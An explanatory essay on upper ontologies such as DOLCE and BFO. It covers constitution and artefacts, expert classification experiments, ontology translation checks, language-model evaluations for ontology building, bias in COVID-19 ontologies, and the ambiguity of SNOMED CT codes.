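Qualities are things we can perceive or measure, such as the colour of one particular rose. Each rose has its own colour in this sense, and if two roses match exactly, their colours occupy the same position, called a quale, in a space of possible colours. Masolo and colleagues defend this arrangement with ordinary sentences such as "The color of this rose turned to brown in one week." Red itself did not turn brown, so the sentence must be about something that lasted all week while its quale changed.

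Abstracts have no location in space or time and are not qualities. Sets and facts are examples, but the 2003 version develops only one class of abstracts, the regions of quality spaces, such as the red part of the colour space. Places and stretches of time are also regions. *Foundational ontologies in action* points out that BFO instead treats places as continuants and times as occurrents.

### A statue and its clay

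Masolo and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy. At 9 a.m. someone buys a portion of clay, called Lumpl. At 2 p.m. the buyer makes it into a statue, called Goliath. At 3 p.m. the buyer replaces Goliath's left hand with a new one and throws the old hand in the dustbin. At 2:30 p.m., the statue and the clay occupy exactly the same place, but they are two separate things in DOLCE.

| | Lumpl (the clay) | Goliath (the statue) |
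|---|---|---|
| Category in DOLCE | amount of matter | non-agentive physical object |
| At 9 a.m. | exists | does not exist yet |
| If somebody squashes it | survives | does not survive |
| After the new hand | partly on the table, partly in the dustbin | all on the table |
| In a world without artists or intentions | could exist | could not exist |

If Lumpl and Goliath were one thing, whatever was true of one would be true of the other, and every row of the table would be a contradiction. The 9 a.m. row is the weakest evidence that they are two things, because "statue" might name a phase of the clay, as "teenager" names a phase of a person. The person was not a teenager ten years ago, but nobody concludes that the teenager and the person are two things. The replaced hand is harder to explain this way, because a phase of the clay cannot be all on the table while some of the clay is in the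 dustbin.

DOLCE connects the two by a relation called constitution. The clay constitutes the statue from two o'clock until three, and a slightly different amount of clay constitutes it afterwards. If one thing constitutes another, the second does not constitute the first. Nothing can therefore constitute itself, so the clay and the statue are distinct.

When Masolo and colleagues put a similar example into symbols, they seem to have swapped the names of the statue and the clay. Read literally, their formula makes the statue constitute the clay. Another axiom requires some matter to constitute the statue. This matter cannot be the same clay, because two things cannot constitute each other, so a prover would deduce that a second portion of matter occupies the same place. A reader can easily correct the mistake, but a consistency check might not reveal it, because the axioms allow three things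 in one place.

The developers also listed as "debatable" an axiom that would limit such overlaps. Under this axiom, physical things that share a place throughout their existence are identical. Suppose water froze all at once in a swan-shaped mould and later melted all at once. The swan and the ice would then be one thing, which contradicts the rest of DOLCE, where nothing is both an object and an amount of matter.

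OCHRE, which Luc Schneider developed at the University of Geneva, allows only one object in each place. The statue and the clay are two aspects of that object, and each aspect is a bundle of features. In the worked example, mass and volume are essential to the clay, while form and colour are essential to the statue. Crushing the statue leaves the object with the clay's bundle but not the statue's.

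Masolo and colleagues point out that OCHRE's fewer categories need not mean fewer entities, since it needs all the bundles. They also prove that any structure obeying OCHRE's axioms can be converted into one that obeys a reduced set of DOLCE's, with each of these bundles becoming an endurant. So Schneider's aspects serve much the same purpose as DOLCE's objects. The two ontologies differ in how many things they count on the table, but both can represent the same history in this example.

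The choice still matters to whoever writes the software. A museum that uses DOLCE can give the statue and the clay different dates of origin without a conflict. But if it records a weight of 5 kilograms for each, it has to stop the program from adding the two weights when it calculates the load on a shelf.

### Artefacts and social objects

Nothing in the 2003 axioms requires a statue to have a sculptor. Hammers, houses and human bodies all fall under non-agentive physical objects, and the remark about artists and intentions appears only in the prose. Later work added artefacts as a category. Borgo, Porello and Troquard, in *Logical Operators for Ontological Modeling*, give a definition developed within DOLCE, by which a technical artefact is a physical object that an agent creates through two intentional acts. The agent selects some material thing and attributes a technical capacity to it.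 In symbols, a is an artefact if and only if:

∃e ∃g ∃y ∃q IntentionalSel(e, g, a, y, q)

This means that in some event e, an agent g obtains a by intentionally selecting y and attributing capacity q to it. The selected thing y and the artefact a coexist.

In BFO, the pebble on a desk only gains a role when somebody uses it as a paperweight. In DOLCE, selecting the pebble creates a new object, the paperweight, in the same place as the pebble. Vieu, Borgo and Masolo (2008), in *Artefacts and Roles*, call this strategy "entity stacking". Borgo and colleagues also discuss two stricter definitions. One, from engineering design, requires a deliberate production process, and the other, from the philosophy of technology, requires someone to carry out a plan to make the object. The pebble fails both because nobody made it. All three definitions mention an agent who acts intentionally.

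Borgo, Ferrario and colleagues (2023), in *DOLCE*, describe two ways to record a wooden table. The table is an artefact distinct from the wood if being a table is essential to it, but if being a table is a temporary condition, "table" is a role that some object plays. DOLCE is neutral between these, so users don't have to accept a separate object for every use, and two conforming databases may differ on whether a table ceases to exist when its owner turns it into a door.

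Social objects include laws, currencies and companies, and the 2003 axioms make them depend on individuals. A currency can exist only while some society does, a society only while there are social agents, and a social agent only while there is an "agentive physical object", such as a person. A prover given a record that a currency exists today can therefore deduce that at least one agent exists today. Masolo and colleagues call this part of their work "very preliminary".

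Roles and concepts were added to DOLCE later, also as social objects. In one example from Borgo and colleagues, a teacher resigns at the start of spring break and his replacement starts after it. The post exists throughout, although nobody holds it during the break. In another example, the social concept of marriage persists while one legal concept of marriage replaces another.

### Whether DOLCE contains a model of people

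DOLCE's categories depend on human perception and convention, but they do not require the ontology to contain a model of people, because where a category comes from is different from what statements using it are about. For example, the colour space reflects human vision, and "red is opposite to green" would probably not hold in a space designed for bees. The sentence is still about positions in the space, so a program can use it to sort tins of paint without representing eyes or people.

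However, someone who had never seen a person could estimate the length of a human leg from the chair, and a program with enough information about optics could perhaps infer something about human eyes from the shape of the colour space. Designers who want to keep all information about people out of a system would therefore have to check more than the statements that mention people.

The 2003 version of DOLCE includes agentive objects, "to which we ascribe intentions, beliefs, and desires", and mental objects, which include percepts. But none of its primitive relations connects a person with something that the person believes. Ferrario and Oltramari (2004), in *Towards a Computational Ontology of Mind*, proposed a separate ontology to fit onto DOLCE, with a relation of "aboutness" that links a mental state to a mental object, for a given agent at a given time. This relation would let a database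 record that Ana was thinking of the statue at noon.

Even a record of somebody's intentions is not a human model, if that means something that predicts what people believe, want or do. Borgo and colleagues describe a man who walks towards the station, turns round and goes home. They represent this with two plans, one for each destination, with the first present until he turns and the second from then on. A program could use their formulas to report that he changed his plan, but not to work out why he did or whether he will do it again tomorrow, because they contain no rules for deriving what he does from what he wants and believes.

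So the inference fails for most of DOLCE, but less clearly for the extensions. Under the artefact definition, "this is a hammer" is a statement about somebody's past intention. Gangemi's *DOLCE-Lite-Plus*, a simplified version with 198 classes, keeps actions, social units and plans in separate modules, so the designer of a restricted system could try leaving these out.

### Common sense as a guide to science

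A realist can object that common sense has often been wrong and that science progresses partly by correcting it. Masolo and colleagues give the example of relativity, which treats time as a dimension on a par with the dimensions of space. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that the division between things and events is only an accident of human history and cognition. Colour is a more practical example. A screen can mix red and green light into a yellow that looks the same as a sodium lamp's. A colour space modelled on human vision gives both yellows the same position, but a chemist who wants to detect sodium has to tell them apart.

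DOLCE can accommodate the chemist because DOLCE-CORE, a 2009 revision that Borgo and colleagues describe, allows several spaces for the same quality, so one could represent appearance and another the wavelengths. The division between endurants and perdurants cannot be adjusted in this way. But BFO, which its developers intend to describe reality as science finds it, has nearly the same division, so on this point the realist objection counts against BFO as much as against DOLCE.

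The usual reply is that an ontology for exchanging information must above all be shared, and people share common sense whether or not it is true. A furniture factory and its customers have to agree about tables, but they don't need a view on relativity. Schneider doubts that anyone can derive categories from how people speak, and he calls common sense "a moving target". But he supports the reply by arguing that we can interpret a stranger's words only if we assume that the stranger shares most of our beliefs about our surroundings. He adds that nothing guarantees these beliefs are true.

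How far people share DOLCE's particular categories is an empirical question that a handful of English sentences about a rose cannot settle. The developers' work on WordNet, a large database of English words, provides mixed evidence. They found "Anticipation" and "Imaginary Place" grouped with physical objects under "Entity", and had to rearrange WordNet's upper levels substantially to fit DOLCE. They could reply that DOLCE describes the categories underneath language rather than the groupings that lexicographers happen to choose. But in that case DOLCE also corrects the record of ordinary usage, so it differs less sharply from a revisionary ontology than the word "Descriptive" in its name suggests.

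Borgo and colleagues cite 25 large projects that reuse a simplified version of DOLCE, in fields from water quality to textile manufacturing. They also report that researchers used this version to find and fix millions of inconsistencies in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, including modelling mistakes that DBpedia's own axioms had not revealed. The DBpedia work is better evidence of DOLCE's usefulness than the number of projects, because researchers found real errors by applying its distinctions. It does not show that the benefit came from following common sense, since BFO makes many of the same distinctions and researchers might have found the same errors with it.

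## Tests of how upper ontologies are applied and translated

An upper ontology helps people combine their data only if those people put the same things in the same categories. Suppose one hospital classifies a fever as a quality of the patient and another classifies it as a process. A program that searches both databases for processes will miss every fever at the first hospital. The developers of BFO and DOLCE have mostly defended their categories with arguments and examples, and only a few researchers have tested how people apply them.

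### Eight experts and 46 travel phrases

Stevens, Lord and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying Domain Entities under Upper Ontology Classes*, describe what they believe was the first systematic test. Of the 16 BFO contributors they invited, eight completed the survey, rating their own expertise at 4.6 out of 5 on average. Each read 46 phrases about travel, such as "drinking a beer" in the sentence "I like drinking a beer with my pizza", chose a category for each phrase from a menu, and rated their confidence in the choice. The categories came from BFO 1.1, which was more familiar at the time than BFO 2.0.

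Stevens and colleagues had chosen their own answers beforehand. On average, 51% of the experts matched these answers. All eight experts matched them for ten of the phrases, and none did for nine.

| Phrase | Answer of Stevens and colleagues | Experts who gave it | Experts' most common answer | Experts who gave that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tourist | role | 8 | role | 8 |
| drinking a beer | process | 8 | process | 8 |
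| to wash | function | 3 | process | 5 |
| clubbing | process aggregate | 0 | process | 7 |
| vacation location | spatial region | 0 | site | 6 |
| flood plain | spatiotemporal interval | 0 | site | 7 |
| surface of pool table | two-dimensional region | 0 | object boundary | 4 |

Seven of the nine phrases with no matching answers concerned regions of space or of space and time, and the experts often preferred "site". In BFO, the position of a site, such as a hotel room, depends on the things around it, while a spatial region is a piece of space itself. One expert explained that a holiday resort can't be a spatial region because it moves through space with the Earth.

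The experts had no difficulty with roles but disagreed about the one phrase meant to name a function. A single phrase is weak evidence, but it suggests that familiarity with a category doesn't guarantee agreement about it, since about a fifth of the ontologies in a large biomedical collection use BFO's "function". Across all the categories, Stevens and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.52) between how many ontologies use a category and how often the experts matched the expected answer.

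They also measured how well the experts agreed among themselves. For this they used Fleiss' kappa, which allows for the agreement that a group would reach by luck:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of experts who gave the same answer, averaged over all the phrases. For clubbing, seven experts chose "process", which makes 21 matching pairs out of a possible 28, so the share is 0.75. Pₑ is the share of pairs that would be expected to match if each expert chose categories at random, at the rates the whole group actually used them. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

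The experts scored 0.52. If they had used two dozen categories equally often, Pₑ would be about 0.04 and P about 0.54, so two experts would have given the same answer only a little more than half the time.

The 51% measures how often the experts gave the expected answers, which may themselves be wrong, as Stevens and colleagues accept. For example, seven of eight BFO specialists thought that clubbing was a process. The menu may also have been faulty. They describe it as listing only the lowest-level categories, yet the expected answer for "space" and "vacation location" was "spatial region", a higher-level category. If nobody could choose it, these two phrases were bound to score zero. However, leaving them out raises the average only to 53%, and kappa doesn't depend on the expected answers.

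Everyone saw the phrases in the same order, and the answers matched less well in the second half of the survey. This may be partly because people were tired, and partly because the spatiotemporal categories came last. BFO 2.0 dropped several of the categories that caused disagreement, including "process aggregate", so the figures may not hold for people who use a current version. The experts were less confident about the phrases they disagreed on, so they would often have known when to ask for a second opinion.

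### Turning the choice into questions

In *BFO Classifier* (2022), Emeruem, Keet and colleagues tried to make choosing a category easier with a tool that takes the user through a series of questions. One is whether the thing persists and maintains its identity through time. "Yes" leads to the continuants and "no" to the occurrents. Further questions narrow the choice, and the tool can then write the result into the user's ontology. The questions are hard to word well. Emeruem and colleagues point out that experts know occurrents keep their identity too, and that the relevant distinction is between persisting and unfolding.

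An ontologist tested the tool on two published ontologies, one about clinical trials and one about food for diabetic patients, by removing their existing links to BFO and using the tool to classify 33 branches again. Nine branches returned to their original category, 19 moved to a more specific one, and five went somewhere different. Moving to a more specific category, as when "medical device" went from "material entity" to "object", doesn't contradict the old placement, so the new and old classifications disagreed on five branches. Only one person answered the tool's questions, so the test doesn't show whether two users would reach the same category.

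For the next version of the tool, Bernabé, Keet and colleagues (2023), in *A Method to Improve Alignments Between Domain and Foundational Ontologies*, examined ten ontologies that use BFO and found seven kinds of mistake. One ontology, for example, classified an exercise intervention as a material entity, although it unfolds in time. Another classified "author" as a material entity instead of a role. The entries under "quality" ranged from race to the setting of a device. Half of BFO's 34 classes had nothing directly under them.

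Even these verdicts can be disputed. Bernabé and colleagues object to classifying enzymes as material entities because they think being an enzyme is a role that a protein plays. But by BFO's definitions, speeding up a reaction looks more like a function, since evolution shaped the protein to do it, and a protein with that function is a material entity.

The new version of the tool rewords the questions and adds everyday examples, such as the last step of a dancing session. Two ontology developers who had not seen the tool before tried both versions. With the new one, they reached more specific categories and felt more confident. Both later became co-authors of the paper. A larger group of independent users would be a better test.

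### Whether the effort pays off

Keet had earlier tested whether upper ontologies are worth learning, in *The Use of Foundational Ontologies in Ontology Development* (2011). After a lecture on DOLCE, BFO and part-whole relations, participants built an ontology, and about a third of them chose to start from an upper ontology. On average, they added more new classes and fewer new relations than those who started from scratch. Because participants chose for themselves, the more motivated ones may have been more likely to pick the upper ontology.

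In *Foundational Ontologies*, Keet and Khan (2022) cite this experiment and another on data models, and conclude that using any upper ontology is better than using none. This is awkward for anyone who believes that one of them has the right categories, because if BFO, DOLCE and other upper ontologies all help, the benefit may come simply from having to ask what kind of thing each term stands for.

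Biomedicine offers even less evidence, although BFO has many users there. Bernabé, Queralt-Rosinach and colleagues (2023), in *The use of foundational ontologies in biomedical research*, reviewed 79 papers published between 2004 and 2021. BFO appeared in 42 of them, DOLCE in 17 and SUMO in three. Researchers claimed that upper ontologies make data easier to combine, improve automated reasoning and speed up development, and their most common complaint was complexity. Only one of the 79 papers reported an experiment that tested such claims, and its results were inconclusive. Of the 49 papers that described how an ontology was built, four used a formal method to evaluate the ontology.

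The choice between upper ontologies can also affect how well people understand the models built with them. *Comprehending 3D and 4D ontology-driven conceptual models* (Verdonck, Gailly and de Cesare, 2020) compared the Unified Foundational Ontology (UFO), which takes the 3D view of objects, with the Business Object Reference Ontology (BORO), which takes the 4D view. Master's students at Ghent University received training in one of the two and then answered multiple-choice questions about three diagrams. The abstract gives 158 participants, but the description of the experiment gives 156, with 78 in each group.

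On a diagram about the start and end of company projects, the 3D group scored 82% and the 4D group 59%. Verdonck and colleagues had expected the 4D group to do better, because 4D objects extend through time by definition. The 3D group also did slightly better on a diagram of communication protocols (81% against 78%), as the researchers had predicted. On a diagram of aircraft parts, the 3D group scored 59% and the 4D group 60%, which was not a significant difference. Students in the 4D group rated the diagram about projects as the easiest of the three, although their score on it was their lowest.

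The paper overstates the gap between the groups on the harder problem-solving questions. It reports 14 points, but its totals are for the protocol diagram alone. Averaging all three diagrams gives about 82% and 70%, a gap of about 11 points.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the 4D view itself. The UFO version of the protocol diagram showed the client and the supplier as two labelled classes, while the BORO version showed them as two places in a relation. A 4D ontology with a clearer way of drawing relations might have done better. Verdonck and colleagues also tested how well students read diagrams, not how well BORO helps merge old computer systems, which is what its designers wanted it for.

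### One car, two entities

Organizations that chose different upper ontologies still need to exchange data. British defence and security systems use the Information Exchange Standard (IES) to share statements about people, events and places. IES builds on BORO and takes the 4D view, so translating between IES and BFO also means translating between the 4D and 3D views. In *Constraining ontology mappings using metaphysical choices*, Giacomo De Colle, Helena Blackmore and Chris Partridge propose a way to check such translations.

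One analysis starts from the most unified thing an ontology could contain, a piece of matter taken together with the stretch of space and time it fills as a single entity. A designer can keep this entity whole or divide it. One division separates a persisting object from its history. Others separate an object from the space it occupies, or a process from the moment it begins. BFO makes all of these divisions and IES makes none. Similarly, DOLCE treats a statue and its clay as two objects, while other ontologies count only one.

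A car in IES is a single thing extended in space and time. In BFO it becomes at least two things, the car itself and its history, which is a process. Neither can exist without the other, so a translation that produces only one of them is incomplete. If IES records that an engine is part of a car, BFO needs at least four entities (the engine, the car and their two histories), and it must record what the engine and its history are each part of.

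Representing Winston Churchill's birth in BFO requires at least five entities. De Colle and colleagues list Churchill, the site and spatial regions he occupied, the process of his birth, the instant it began, and the regions of time and spacetime it occupied. The minimum is smaller than this list because, in practice, the designers of a translation generate only the entities their users need.

These minimum numbers allow a program to check a translation without understanding it:

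1. The program converts a set of IES records into BFO.
2. It labels each new BFO entity with the IES entity from which it came.
3. It counts the BFO entities that have each label.
4. It flags any car with fewer than two, and Churchill's birth if it has fewer than five.

De Colle and colleagues ran this check on a few small examples, using queries in SPARQL, a standard language for searching web data. They don't report how many mistakes it found or missed. The check should catch a translation that leaves out the car's history, but a count alone wouldn't catch one that pairs the car with a different car's history. A minimum count also wouldn't catch unnecessary entities.

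### When a translation empties a class

Rovai (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, checked translations of IES by merging the two ontologies, adding axioms to connect their classes, and having a theorem prover look for classes that could no longer have any members.

Rovai connects IES with BFO by treating an "entity" in IES, which covers people and vehicles, as a kind of "history" in BFO. A car in IES therefore corresponds to the history of a car in BFO. This leaves none of the 511 classes in IES empty. Equating IES entities with BFO's "material entities" is the more obvious choice, but combined with Rovai's other connections it empties 101 classes. Those connections make everything that IES regards as extended in space and time an occurrent in BFO, whereas a material entity is a continuant, and nothing in BFO can be both. Making IES entities only a kind of material entity still empties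 100 classes.

A merged ontology can be consistent even when many of its classes are empty, because an axiom about witnesses is true if there are no witnesses. Rovai found this when he connected IES with the Higher Quality Data Model (HQDM), another 4D vocabulary. A simple version of the translation passed the usual consistency check but left 100 classes, including "witness" and "arresting officer", unable to have any members. The contradiction would have appeared only when a police force recorded a witness.

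IES and HQDM share the 4D view, but that didn't prevent misunderstandings. An event in IES lasts for some time and has participants, and its counterpart in HQDM is an "activity". HQDM uses "event" for an instantaneous boundary.

Rovai requires that a translation neither makes any more classes empty nor adds new conclusions about how the classes of either ontology relate to each other. These are useful tests of whether a translation does damage, but it can pass them without being informative. For example, Rovai's own translation into BFO describes every IES state only as "some kind of occurrent", which is safe but uninformative.

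### Language models as ontology builders

Several groups have had language models do this work, and the meaning of their scores depends on what they compared the models with. Most compared them with choices that people had already made. Lopes, Carbonera and colleagues describe earlier programs of this kind in *Unveiling influential factors in classifying domain entities into top-level ontology concepts*. One placed terms under DOLCE's categories and scored 94% on F1, which combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. Another placed terms from 81 ontologies under BFO and averaged 62%. That average gives rare categories as much weight as common ones, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. In either case, a program that learned to classify authors as material entities would be marked correct wherever people had made the same mistake.

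*OntoURL* (2025) also takes its correct answers from existing ontologies. One question is which class "PerkinElmer", a company name, belongs to in an ontology of software. A good score shows that a model can reproduce the ontology's answer, which is useful to someone who has adopted that ontology but is not evidence that the classification is good.

Drafting a whole ontology is harder than placing terms. *CQ4OE* (2026), from the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, tested how well nine language models draft ontologies from competency questions. It compared the drafts with reference ontologies that contained the classes, relations and axioms needed to answer each question. The models were better at recovering terms named in the questions than at building the hierarchy, relations and axioms. This is plausible because a question supplies the terms but not the axioms that connect them.

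In *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026), two knowledge engineers from the project reviewed 429 links that a language model had proposed between classes. They accepted 85% of the links within a single field and 75% of those between fields. On the 274 links that both engineers reviewed, they agreed 90.5% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.72, because two people who accept most links would agree about two thirds of the time by chance. This is higher than the BFO experts' kappa of 0.52, but the engineers had an easier task, since they only had to accept or reject a suggestion.

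*Specific Domain Ontology Construction Using Large Language Models* (2026) had specialists grade draft ontologies on five-point scales in questionnaires. This avoids rewarding a model for copying someone else's ontology. However, each specialist judged only four of GPT-4's drafts, so a difference between two drafts may partly reflect who graded them.

Rovai compared the output of two language models with the mapping that his prover had certified. An ordinary model matched the mapping on six of 12 items, and a model with extra training on IES matched it on seven. Both models equated "event" in IES with "event" in HQDM. Rovai credits the prover-guided search with avoiding this mistake, but the search started from a hand-compiled list of pairs that already included a warning about this one.

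### What the axioms leave open

Each of the eight experts could have built an ontology from their own answers without contradicting BFO's axioms. The axioms prevent anything from being both a site and a process, but they contain nothing about flood plains or clubbing. By Gruber's behavioural definition, all eight experts would have been committed to BFO, but their databases would still have been incompatible.

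BFO's developers could reply that each phrase had one right answer and the other answers were mistakes. Stevens and colleagues designed the survey on that basis, assuming that a thing belongs in the same place in BFO whatever the ontology is for, and that all BFO experts share its outlook. But some of the disagreement may have been about what the phrases meant. One expert noted that a beach can be either a material object or a region, and the survey gave the experts no chance to ask which was meant. In ordinary work an ontologist would ask a subject expert. This would probably improve agreement, but by adding information that BFO does not supply.

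Some differences between upper ontologies are missing from their axioms. Keet and Khan point out that the logic behind most ontology software can't enforce BFO's principle of instantiation, so a user could add "unicorn" to an ontology based on BFO and a prover would report no error.

The low agreement shows that accepting the same axioms isn't enough to make people use the terms in the same way. They also need a shared understanding of how to apply them, and even people who had helped to develop BFO lacked this for some categories. For the word "moment", in a sentence about stepping out of a plane, the eight experts gave five different answers. The low agreement doesn't show that BFO's categories are useless, since all eight gave the same answer for tourists, bus drivers and drinking a beer.

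## Medical and biological vocabularies

The experts who disagreed about flood plains and clubbing only had to categorize phrases they were given. The designers of a medical vocabulary also have to decide which classes it will contain. A doctor treating a patient, a ministry counting deaths and a laboratory studying genes need different classes, even for the same disease.

*Bias in ontologies* (Keet, 2021) lists eight types of bias that can affect these decisions. The examples in the table come from that paper.

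| Type of bias | Example |
|---|---|
| Philosophical | DOLCE has a category for abstract things and BFO does not |
| Purpose | a database has a yes/no field for a treatment instead of describing the treatment |
| Scientific | ontologies disagree about whether a virus is an organism |
| Granularity | a conflict database records a bombed state hospital only as a government building |
| Linguistic | French separates rivers that reach the sea (*fleuves*) from those that join another river (*rivières*), but English does not |
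| Socio-cultural | a vocabulary for online shops assumes that customers who pay on delivery pay in cash |
| Political or religious | one designer writes "terrorist organisation" where another would write "aggrieved group" |
| Economic | experts argue for classifying obesity as a disease because this would help to fund treatment |

Keet regards the philosophical, purpose, scientific and economic biases as deliberate, and the other four as either deliberate or accidental. The ontology alone often doesn't reveal which. A class may be missing because the designers didn't need it, ran out of time, or preferred to leave it out.

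### One patient on a ventilator

Keet shows how purpose affects a vocabulary by modelling the same fact, that a COVID-19 patient is on a ventilator, in three ways. In her notation, ⊑ means "is a kind of" and ∃ means "some".

- A designer who wants a detailed, reusable ontology makes ventilation a kind of treatment and has patients take part in treatments: Ventilation ⊑ Treatment, and HospitalisedPatient ⊑ ∃participatesIn.Treatment.
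- A designer who wants a fast database gives each patient a yes/no field: Patient ⊑ ∃isOnVentilator.Boolean.
- A designer who wants to index research papers collects labels, such as "mechanical ventilation" and "ventilator support", and links them to a broader term and to the related term "patient".

The detailed model treats each period of ventilation as a separate entity, so a hospital can record when each one began. Smith and Ceusters wanted a separate entity for Werner's headache for the same reason. The yes/no field cannot distinguish one period from two. The list of labels contains no facts about patients, but a search using it would find a paper whose title uses an unusual phrase.

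The detailed model is also flawed, because its second axiom, read literally, requires every hospitalised patient to receive some treatment, which excludes anyone admitted only for observation.

### Three COVID-19 ontologies

Keet then examined three ontologies that separate groups had developed early in the pandemic, in versions from July and August 2020.

CIDO, whose structure follows BFO, is meant for combining research data about the coronavirus, drugs and vaccines. Its developers made "COVID-19 experimental drug in clinical trial" a subclass of "COVID-19 drug", and defined every COVID-19 drug as a treatment for the disease. According to Keet, if somebody linked CIDO to a register of clinical trials and searched for all COVID-19 drugs, the results would include hydroxychloroquine, which researchers were still testing and which is not an effective treatment.

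Keet also found signs of CIDO's American origins. The only testing sites it listed were drive-through facilities and organisations authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. She also criticised its label "presumptive positive", which she took to cover people awaiting a result, most of whom would turn out not to be infected. At the time, US health authorities used the phrase for people who had tested positive and were waiting for a second laboratory to confirm it. If CIDO's developers meant this, the label was reasonable, but a clinic in another country could easily have misapplied it in the way Keet expected.

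CODO, developed in India, is for recording cases and patients, so it has many simple data fields. The only infected family member it can represent is a spouse. A clinic using it could not record that a patient had caught the virus from a grandmother or a live-in nanny, and would lose a link in the chain of infection. Keet suggests replacing the family with the household.

COVoc is a vocabulary from the European Bioinformatics Institute for sorting scientific papers. The only biological sex it listed was male, although researchers had published on women and COVID-19 by March 2020. It listed two continents and ten countries, and counted West Africa as a country. It also classified viruses as organisms. Keet counts this as a scientific error, though elsewhere in the paper she uses the question of whether viruses are organisms to illustrate disagreement between ontologies.

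Keet found socio-cultural and political biases in all three and economic bias in none. Another assessor might have sorted the problems differently. For example, she treats CIDO's premature inclusion of drugs as socio-cultural optimism and records no scientific bias in that ontology. But the examples are easy to check, and most would affect what somebody could record or retrieve.

### What a fracture code stands for

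The COVID-19 ontologies were small and new, but SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for patients' health records, had 358,723 active concepts in November 2022. SNOMED International, which maintains it, says that over 80 countries use it. If a doctor enters the code for "fracture of femur", software can use SNOMED CT's hierarchy to retrieve that record in a search for a broader class of injuries.

It is hard to say what a SNOMED CT code refers to. In *SNOMED CT's Ontological Commitment*, Schulz and Cornet (2009) found that different parts of the vocabulary make sense only if the codes are read in different ways. A code for an injury might stand for the injury itself, for the situation of a patient who has it, or for an entry in the record.

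Suppose a cyclist breaks both thigh bones in one crash, and the hospital records "fracture of femur" at each of three visits. The last two rows of the table concern other SNOMED codes.

| | The injury | The patient's situation | The record entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one instance is | a broken bone | a period of life with at least one broken femur | a line in the record |
| How many there are | 2 | 1 | 3 |
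| When the bones have healed | no fracture remains | the period is over | the entries remain |
| If the doctor was wrong and nothing was broken | never existed | never existed | the entries still exist |
| Is a fracture of the radius and ulna a fracture of the radius? | no | yes | yes, if an entry about both bones counts as an entry about each |
| Is a denied tonsillectomy a tonsillectomy? | no | no | yes, if an entry about a refusal counts as an entry about the operation |

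SNOMED CT classifies a fracture of both forearm bones, the radius and the ulna, under fractures of each. This is correct if the classes describe patients, since anyone who has broken both bones has broken the radius, but wrong if they describe injuries, because the broken radius is only part of the double fracture.

Schulz and Cornet give a similar example from cardiology. The tetralogy of Fallot is a combination of four heart abnormalities, one of which is a narrowed pulmonary valve, and SNOMED CT classified the whole combination as a kind of narrowed valve. They compare this to classifying a traffic light as a kind of red light, an analogy they borrow from Harold Solbrig, whom Smith and Ceusters also quoted.

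No single interpretation of the codes makes every statement in the vocabulary true. A "denied tonsillectomy" can be a kind of tonsillectomy only if the codes stand for records. The definition of "tonsillectomy planned" is wrong under every interpretation, because it implies that a tonsillectomy exists, although the patient may cancel it. These were not isolated mistakes, since Schulz and Cornet counted 77,000 concepts that had one of their components as a parent.

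The SNOMED community first interpreted the codes for findings and disorders as conditions, which could be bodily structures, processes or dispositions. According to Schulz (2013), in *SNOMED CT's Condition / Situation approach related to OGMS*, this reading did not solve the problem of the double fracture. He concluded that only the situation reading fits the existing hierarchy. He also reported that modellers who knew SNOMED CT well often disagreed when they tried to sort the findings into conditions and situations.

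Schulz, Case and colleagues (2021), in *SNOMED CT and Basic Formal Ontology*, proposed reading every finding or disorder as "having something". They pointed out that SNOMED CT already has separate concepts for abnormal structures. The definition of a fracture, for example, refers to a bone and to a "morphologic abnormality", the break itself, so the disorder can be read as the patient's having that break. This reading also helps with poorly understood diseases, because a record can state that someone has rheumatoid arthritis without anyone having settled exactly what the disease is.

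Ceusters and Pengput, in *Axiomatizing SNOMED CT Disorders*, object that the codes would then not mean what they appear to mean. A doctor who reads "cholangiocarcinoma of biliary tract" will think of a tumour, not of having one. As realists, they would not accept the double fracture as a kind of single fracture. They note that older oddities such as "both testes is a testis" have been removed from SNOMED CT, but that the double fracture was kept because it makes records easier to retrieve.

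The need to retrieve records determined how the codes were organized. A surgeon who searches for patients with a broken radius wants the results to include those who have also broken the ulna. A researcher who counts broken bones has to treat the same codes differently.

### SNOMED International's current guidance

SNOMED International has not settled on one reading. Its guide for authors, *Clinical Finding and Disorder*, describes a disorder as "always and necessarily an abnormal clinical state". By default, a finding in a patient's record is present, current and about that patient. This suggests that "fracture of femur" in a record means that the patient has a broken femur now, which is close to the situation reading.

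However, the same page describes clinical findings as "the active acquisition of subjective or objective information", and disorders are a subclass of findings. Taken literally, this would make a broken femur an act of collecting information. The guide still uses this wording, which Ceusters and Pengput criticized in an earlier version.

The guide also separates nystagmus, an involuntary movement of the eyes, into a disorder and a finding. Somebody who has just spun round has only the finding, while a patient between episodes has only the disorder. The guide adds that disorders can be present when nobody can observe them, but findings can't. Since every disorder is a finding, these two statements conflict unless "finding" here excludes disorders.

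Some members of SNOMED's modelling advisory group have defended such looseness. In SNOMED International's *Basic Formal Ontology Discussion*, a draft summary of their emails, Peter Hendler gives the example of asthma, where BFO would separate the disposition to have attacks from the attacks. He objects that patients with asthma usually have some symptoms all the time and that no particular severity marks the start of an attack. Clinicians find "chronic" and "acute" more useful, and he expects they would switch to another vocabulary if SNOMED CT forced BFO's distinction on them. Schulz answers that both the disposition and the attacks exist in the patient, and that a general class, "asthma", could cover either when the distinction doesn't matter. This would keep the distinction for researchers without requiring doctors to use it.

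### Codes for counting and billing

Viral pneumonia is both an infection and a disease of the lungs, and SNOMED CT classifies it as both. In the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains, it appears only among diseases of the respiratory system. Hendler considers this a serious disadvantage, because a search for infectious diseases would miss it. But the ICD is mainly for statistics, and if a death from viral pneumonia counted under two headings, the totals would add up to more than the number of deaths.

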